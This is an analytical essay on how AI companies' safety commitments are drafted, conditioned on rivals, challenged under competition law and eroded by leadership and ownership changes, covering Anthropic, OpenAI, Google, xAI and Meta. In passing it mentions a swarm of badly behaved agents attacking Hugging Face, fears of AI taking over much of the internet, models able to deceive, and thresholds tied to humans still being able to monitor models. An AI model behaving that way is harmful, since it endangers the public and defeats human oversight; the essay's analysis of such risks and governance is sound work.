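Critics reply that a rule doesn't constrain a company that drops it when following it becomes a disadvantage. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that policies like this one "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They expected that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company founded for safety would end up acting like any other. Announcing the change is more honest than continuing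 to make a promise the company won't keep, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection, because the people relying on the commitment are no better off.

The critics are right about the pause, which apparently never took effect before Anthropic removed it from the policy. But they go too far if they mean that the policy never constrained anything. It seems to have affected how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, even if it never stopped a release. The policy gave the company a reason to have stronger safeguards ready, and Anthropic used them without being certain that the model required them. Those safeguards cost money and sometimes got in the way of legitimate users.

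Karnofsky's argument also has a gap, because pressure to declare a model safe is at least as much an argument against self-assessment as against pausing. The pressure exists because the people a pause would hurt also decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic relieved the pressure by reducing the consequence of crossing it. The company could instead have kept the rule and given the decision to outside assessors with nothing to lose from a pause. That would have hurt the company far more if the assessors had found that a model had crossed the threshold, and it would not have addressed Kaplan's complaint about competitors.

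### Drafting promises that are harder to escape

These disputes suggest that the wording of a promise can make it harder to evade quietly, but cannot force a determined company to comply. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's text demands, encourages or merely allows, and reached the conclusion in their title. The framework's wording helps explain why. OpenAI heads the column of required safeguards "guidelines", calls the detailed examples at the back "illustrative", and describes its planned responses to long-range autonomy as "potential".

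Numerical limits help most by making broken commitments easier to detect. Because xAI set a numerical limit, anyone with two public documents could spot the problem within a week, while the argument over OpenAI's clause required a close reading of a table and still ended in disagreement. For a limit to be useful, the commitment must state which version of the test applies, whether the model may reason first, which products are exempt, and any other conditions. The test must also measure the danger the company is worried about. Otherwise a developer can meet the limit without making the model safer, or miss it and plausibly reply that the score doesn't matter.

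Conditions should appear next to the duty they limit. OpenAI could have avoided its dispute with a clause like this: "If the Safety Advisory Group cannot rule out High cyber capability, staff may not use the model at scale until the group approves a report on misalignment. The report may argue that the model lacks autonomy." Drafters can't foresee every model, so a framework also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Similarly, a developer could promise to follow the stricter reading of its own framework until it has published a clarification. It could also promise not to publish that clarification in the document that announces the model's release.

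Naming the decision-maker makes an exception harder to disown. OpenAI's framework says the Safety Advisory Group decides when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and the spokesperson cited the group's judgement in defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. Readers therefore know whom to question, although the group works for the company. For Grok Code Fast 1, they have only an unsigned sentence in a model card. Requiring someone to sign each exception and state which limit the model missed would at least prevent a company from leaving that limit unmentioned.

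Notice periods would probably do the most to prevent last-minute amendments. Anthropic's policy required its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic still changed it eight days before a launch. A developer could let stricter rules take effect at once but delay weaker ones for three months, or apply weaker ones only to models it has not yet begun to train. Under the second option, relaxing a standard would not help a company release a model that was already waiting. The drawback is that a company might have to hold back a harmless model because of a rule that everyone now thinks is mistaken. An outside body could have the power to waive the delay in such cases.

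Publishing reasons for a change is the weakest of these devices on its own, since the Seoul signatories had already agreed to explain changes to their commitments and could still make any change they liked. Karnofsky's explanation did let critics argue with his reasons instead of guessing at his motives, and it gives them something to quote if Anthropic later changes course for different reasons. Publishing reasons works better with a notice period, because staff and customers can then object while the old rule is still in force.

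A company can also change its amendment procedure. A notice period for weakening the rules offers little protection if the company can drop it immediately, so the notice period has to apply to changes to the clause that creates it.

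## Restraint that depends on what rivals do

A developer can make a safety commitment conditional on what its rivals do. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the commitment requires less, so the developer may never need to break or amend it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that take competitors' actions into account, and in 2026 several developers publicly called for the whole industry to slow down together.

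### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI put its clause in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires against that kind of danger. It attached four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
2. It must conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
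3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the clause as applying only if a rival releases the system. Under the framework itself, the clause applies even if the rival has only developed it. OpenAI can easily see a release, but it would struggle to confirm what a competitor has built and not released.

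The clause makes sense because if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unguarded model, a refusal from ChatGPT protects few people and mostly annoys honest users. But the second condition is weaker than it looks if each company considers only its own contribution to the risk. In a fifth illustration, again with invented figures, the first unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 5%, and each further model adds half a percentage point. Four more developers could each say their own release barely mattered, but together they would raise the chance to 7%.

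The fourth condition requires OpenAI to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet this condition, though the second condition might prevent that.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges a model's safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The four conditions don't apply to that judgement. A rival's careless release could therefore make a borderline model look acceptable without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards. A careful reader might still notice this in the reasons OpenAI publishes for major releases.

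Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause. Both it and *Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, have an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says Anthropic justified Version 3.0 mainly as a response to a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on every developer, so a company that slows down alone may only let less careful ones take the lead.

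Anthropic's earlier promise was also less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, notes that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. A commenter on the post quotes an earlier essay on such commitments, which said that developers would delay a model "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter thinks it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". That objection seems fair, because when few people notice such a condition, a company gets credit for a stronger promise than it made.

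### What each developer can see

Conditional commitments can still make joint restraint easier. If two developers would each hold back as long as the other did, both can say so, and neither has to fear losing the lead by being cautious. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this depends on each developer seeing what the other does.

Mistakes can end the arrangement even if everybody is honest. Suppose k developers each promise to hold back while all the others do. Let f be the chance that, in a given month, one developer wrongly concludes that a particular rival has broken its word. The developers make k(k − 1) such judgements a month, so the chance that their restraint survives m months is:

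(1 − f)^(k(k − 1)m)

If f is 2%, two developers have about a 62% chance of getting through a year without a mistaken release, and four have about a 5% chance. One mistake is enough to end everyone's restraint, because the mistaken developer releases its model and the others' condition for holding back is then no longer met. The formula overstates the risk because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that developers never check with their rivals. But it shows why a larger group needs much better information.

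OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct would reduce such mistakes. It would also protect a rival that cheats secretly, for example by using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Honest developers would keep holding back and fall behind without being able to prove why. Embedded evaluators at every company could reduce both problems if they could report what they found to someone outside the company.

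Developers don't yet know what safety standards their rivals follow. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

### The calls for joint restraint in 2026

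The first of these calls came in July, when senior staff at several leading developers signed an open letter describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

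Altman raised a similar idea with his staff in September. He told them that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with its rivals, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He doubted that the rivals would all agree.

#### Amodei's September essay

The most detailed proposal came from Dario Amodei on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

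He also said he had not supported the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks current models are much better subjects and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps: developers would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that this commitment was credible because Anthropic gave up money, confidentiality and some freedom to manage. The other two steps would also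 bind its competitors, so they are more requests than commitments.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. He committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI posted only "Dario is right", without making a commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

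The companies that supported Amodei kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within about two weeks, although it then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026), and released Gemini 4 models in October and November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, before it announced its hold on new releases.

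None of these launches clearly contradicts what the leaders had said. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or progress, and none of the leaders had specified a pace. It is almost impossible to show that a company broke a promise to slow down if it never said how fast it would otherwise have gone.

#### Five principles for legislation

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, turned to the law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises the five principles he wants Congress to adopt:

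1. *Risk assessment.* Developers would assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use.
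3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. *A speed limit.* Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. *Pacing.* An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

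Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait as experimental. That wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests the law should require of every company. The difference is reasonable because a company can accept much more restraint when its rivals must do the same. For the same reason, the voluntary wait is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave under the longer one.

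#### OpenAI's capability thresholds

Altman and Brockman published their post on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but before crossing each capability threshold they would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

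To define the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reads N pieces of text in order and gives probability pᵢ to the piece that actually comes next each time, its perplexity is:

exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. At 50%, its perplexity is 2, so a lower figure means better prediction. Developers' figures would be comparable only if they used the same text and divided it up in the same way. Perplexity is also an indirect measure of danger. Later training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests too.

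OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, even though competitors could learn from them. The figures give rivals a little of the information that joint restraint requires, but they still have to trust OpenAI's measurements. The post doesn't include a numerical threshold or name anyone who could stop a developer from crossing one. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

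### The race to the top

Amodei believes competition can also make developers more careful. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers reward it, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. Safety research can spread the same way once a company publishes it. Amodei stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

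Competitors have copied several of Anthropic's practices. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* reports that Anthropic credits its policy with the safety frameworks other companies later published, though the Seoul commitments probably contributed. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of copying because it came within hours of Anthropic's and no agreement required it. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators an employee's full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

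Promising to pause even if rivals don't is the most demanding practice, and it didn't last at Anthropic or at the other companies that the Future of Life Institute found had weakened or dropped such pledges. Companies can evidently copy each other in weakening their commitments as well as in improving them.

Customers also reward restraint less dependably than recruits do. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users said they would move to Anthropic. They may have respected OpenAI's caution, but they wanted a better model. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost much of its lead by holding back Claude Mythos Preview, so whatever customers and recruits gave the company in return didn't make up for the loss.

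Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured either effect, and whether overall risk rises or falls depends on their sizes. If Anthropic's example made each rival's models 20% less risky, but competition from Anthropic left everyone so little time that risk rose by 30%, the overall risk would be 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it was before. If the rise were only 10%, the overall risk would fall to 0.88 times its earlier level.

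Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is a poor one because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's own safety standard badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its good influence while doing less to push the frontier forward. Amodei's best reply is that a developer in second place has less power to attract the recruits whose choices persuade other companies. The evidence supports Amodei on practices that require small or moderate sacrifices, but it gives little reason to expect competition alone to make companies hold back their best models.

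### Competition law

Joint restraint can also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements between rivals, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, regardless of any benefits. They judge other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

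A court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case even a compelling safety reason probably wouldn't make the pact legal. The firm contrasts this with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. That would be much safer legally, but it would include no commitment to delay a model.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that their complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

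Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the later statements as proof that they went ahead anyway. The statements seem weak evidence of an agreement to slow down, given how many models the companies went on to release.

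The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, even though that is the kind of restraint that burdens it most. In their view, the law forbids a developer from agreeing with its rivals to share that burden by slowing down together.

Officials have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks they want barriers that protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. By early October, AI companies had nevertheless approached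 Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

AI developers may not need an antitrust waiver for ordinary safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any developer that had a concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that let companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the companies have more room to collaborate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

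The 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or the timing of releases. A conditional commitment depends on this information. Developers could share reports of a new jailbreak with little legal risk, but telling each other when they plan to train their next models would be much riskier. They also have little official guidance. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a blog post, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by August 2026.

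Legislation could avoid much of this difficulty. If an agency set the thresholds and received the evaluators' reports, developers could rely on each other's restraint without making an agreement or exchanging plans. Amodei calls regulating every American frontier company the most effective method because it also covers those that won't cooperate. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him and objects that the cost would crush new companies and protect Anthropic. How true that is would depend on whether the rules applied only to frontier developers, as Amodei says he intends.

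### Chinese competition

American law cannot make Chinese developers slow down. Hot Air argues that this defeats Amodei's plan, because Chinese companies will not admit Western auditors and are already close behind. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by China's Moonshot AI on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index of AI models. A single index is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable. Alberto, by contrast, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead.

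The size of that lead matters more than whether China joins in. A six-week delay would use up about 15% of a nine-month lead, but most of a two-month one. Amodei thinks the United States has time for reasonable precautions, especially if it restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz believes it has even more time than Amodei suggests.

Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei's opposition to an indefinite pause depends on China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but also because he values AI's benefits and believes developers can build it safely. If China is the real obstacle, he should support a pause that included everyone. If he would oppose even that, a Chinese promise to stop wouldn't change his position.

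Chinese officials and state media have so far rejected Amodei's approach. The Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Their suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while export controls against it remain. President Trump was no more receptive, calling fears that AI will destroy humanity a "HOAX". But Hot Air notes that China's own safety framework warns about AI accelerating its own development, and the US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

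Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. If one of those models reached High capability, OpenAI could invoke its clause on competitors by arguing that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It would still have to show that weakening its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival would hardly restrict OpenAI, because almost any safeguard is stronger than one that users can remove.

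## How changes of leadership and ownership weaken commitments

Even when rivals show restraint, changes inside the organisation that made a promise can weaken it. New leaders may not feel bound by a promise they didn't make. The employees who knew what it was supposed to mean may leave, a new board may replace the one that upheld it, and new owners may have different priorities. The earlier calculation about a leader's expected tenure concerned her own incentives, but her successor's incentives matter as much.

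In the first illustration, a leader held back a profitable release only if she would give up more than $200m to keep her word. Suppose the founder who made the promise would give up to $250m to keep it, but her successor would give up only $50m. The founder holds the model back and the successor releases it, although the chance of detection and the penalty are the same. Outsiders may also blame the successor less because he never made the promise, and that would reduce the penalty.

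AI companies provide few direct tests of whether new leaders or owners weaken safety commitments. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk all led their companies or laboratories in 2023 and still did in late 2026. Inflection is the main exception. Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff in March 2024, eight months after the company agreed to the White House commitments. Under a new chief executive, Inflection backed the Seoul commitments that May, but according to METR it had still not published a safety framework by the end of 2025. By then it had largely stopped competing to build frontier models, so there was little for the commitments to restrain. Most of the other evidence comes from changes below or above the chief executive.

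### OpenAI's board crisis

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to the company's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had.

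More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many were loyal to him, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86bn. Within five days the directors agreed to bring him back. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, lost their board seats. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

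The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a fight over safety, as many people describe it. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that trust had broken down, and concluded that concern about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. No public account shows the directors enforcing a particular commitment on releases, although their complaints included the skipped review of the GPT-4 test in India.

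The outcome still affected any commitment that depended on the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024, and every later director knew that most of the staff might leave if the board dismissed him. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch drew a warning for Anthropic from this, arguing that it is dangerous to assume that real power in an AI company matches what its governing documents say.

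### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, another senior researcher.

Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman before changing his mind, and by most press accounts he was largely absent from the company after the crisis. He and Leike announced that they were leaving on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

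Fortune reported later that month that the team had never come close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One of these people said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant an equal share each year, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

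How much computing power the team was due before it broke up depends heavily on the schedule. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, it had promised 20. Spread evenly over four years, the team was due about four units in the ten months before it broke up. If OpenAI had planned to provide one unit a year for three years and 17 in the last, the team was due less than one. OpenAI could therefore have given the team almost nothing and still claimed to be on schedule, until it disbanded the team with more than three years left.

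It is hard to say how much the change of board contributed. Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI made the promise and when it failed to deliver, so he wasn't abandoning a predecessor's commitment. But one of the team's two leaders had sat on the board in July 2023, and after November neither did. When the team asked for chips that product groups also wanted, it had nobody at the top to insist on the promise. The departures then removed the people best placed to say what OpenAI had meant by it.

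### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit without investors. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped what investors could earn, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit. In October 2025 it replaced this arm with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The new company does not cap investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

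The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board seems to have become stronger after the change in ownership, even though the new owners had more to gain from growth. Altman was a member when OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, but he left that September. Under the terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can order safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

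OpenAI needed the two officials' cooperation because they supervise charities in the states where it operates and where its parent is incorporated. It could not change the terms on its own, the way it can change its Preparedness Framework. The committee's independence is less certain, because nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's. The exception is Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee. No public account shows the committee using its power to halt a release, so outsiders don't know whether it would overrule Altman.

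The agreement could also change. One critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for the company to list its shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general for different terms. The company would still have to persuade the attorneys general to agree.

### A new administration in Washington

On the day he became president, 20 January 2025, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about safety tests on their largest models. His administration doesn't appear to have formally cancelled the White House commitments of 2023, but the officials who had negotiated them were gone, and their successors showed little interest in asking companies about their progress. In Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance told world leaders that he had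 come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

Companies noticed the change of administration. In early March 2025 The Midas Project, a small watchdog, found that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. After TechCrunch reported this, Anthropic said it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The company may have meant nothing by the deletion, but if the government had cared about the commitments, it would probably have asked about the deletion before the watchdog did.

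This is the clearest case of new leaders neglecting a promise because they had not made it. By September 2026, however, the same administration had negotiated its own accord with six companies, so it was not permanently opposed to such promises. A government gets credit for a new accord that it wouldn't get for enforcing its predecessor's, but a new accord also lets the companies leave behind their record under the old one.

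### Erosion under the same leaders

Google dropped its best-known restriction on AI under Sundar Pichai, the same chief executive who had introduced it. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Pichai let the contract lapse and published a set of principles, which included a promise not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both restrictions on 4 February 2025.

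Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Google now promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, which are much harder to check than a ban. Hassabis was one of the people who had insisted, when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, that nobody use its technology for military purposes, as Time later reported. That condition lasted for several years after the sale, but Hassabis was now helping to explain why Google had dropped its wider ban.

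The ban concerned how people used Google's AI, not the release of a dangerous model. Its terms were clear and it needed no technical test, yet Google withdrew it in a day. Employees had secured the ban by threatening to disrupt the company, but they had less power by 2025. Google had dismissed about 50 of them the previous spring after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

Meta is a mixed case. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company was "committed to open source AI", meaning that it would let anyone download its models. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research laboratory, was one of the best-known advocates of that policy. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3bn for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, head of a new superintelligence laboratory. Weeks later, The New York Times reported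 that Wang and his colleagues had discussed replacing Meta's most powerful open model with a closed one. At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In November LeCun announced that he was leaving.

The new leadership may have sped up the change, but Zuckerberg controls Meta and could have refused it. He had left himself an exception in 2024, when he said that Meta would not release a model openly if that became irresponsible. Meta said in 2025 that its position had not changed, and it has continued to release some open models. A more closed policy may be safer, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Meta weakened a promise about access without having to explain which danger had prompted the change.

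The founders who made Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause were still in charge when the company dropped it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post critical of the company, describes an earlier, less formal reversal. It claims that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier forward, then released Claude 3 Opus and later frontier models without acknowledging a change of policy. An impression is weaker than a written commitment, and people may remember such conversations differently. But informal assurances like these are especially easy for a company to forget when it stands to gain from doing so.

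So at the companies, leaders weakened their own promises at least as often as their successors did. A founder may change her mind when a new rival appears or her product becomes more valuable. Keeping the same leaders is therefore a poor safeguard by itself, although a founder who reverses herself has to explain her earlier promises.

### Commitments that outlasted a change

Government testing of models before release continued after the change of administration that sidelined the White House commitments. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on national security. Its staff kept testing models, including GPT-5.3-Codex. The signed agreements and existing team made testing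 easy to continue, but the new officials also wanted to know what American and Chinese models could do in a cyberattack.

The Seoul commitments also survived a change of government in Britain. The Conservatives, who had announced them, lost power six weeks later, but Labour kept both the testing institute and the February 2025 deadline for safety frameworks. Most of the leading developers met that deadline or came close. Each developer could see whether the others had published, which gave it a reason to comply whoever was in office.

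Voters and party rivals likewise kept the two-term convention in place from one president to the next. Two attorneys general supported OpenAI's committee, and a permanent agency supported the testing agreements. In each case, somebody outside the leader's office still wanted the restraint after the original leader had gone. The 20% promise lost its main defenders when the people it benefited left.

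### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to build such a guardian into the company. In 2023 it gave special shares to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that number would rise in stages to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

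Trust-appointed directors gained a majority on Anthropic's board only in April 2026, when the company announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause seven weeks earlier. The majority ended in May, when another trust-appointed director resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

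Anthropic changed its voting rights when it listed its shares on 19 November. The table shows who can decide what, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and accounts of it.

| Group | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No vote on other shareholder matters and no role in daily management |
| The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other board seats | Must agree among themselves |
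| Employees other than founders | Vote on certain limited matters | Their voting shares expire when the founders' special share does |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Cannot outvote the founders |
| Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Mostly hold shares without votes | Can still press the company through contracts and funding |

Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise the company, and before the listing Anthropic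 had to give them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To stop a release, they mostly have to rely on the directors they chose.

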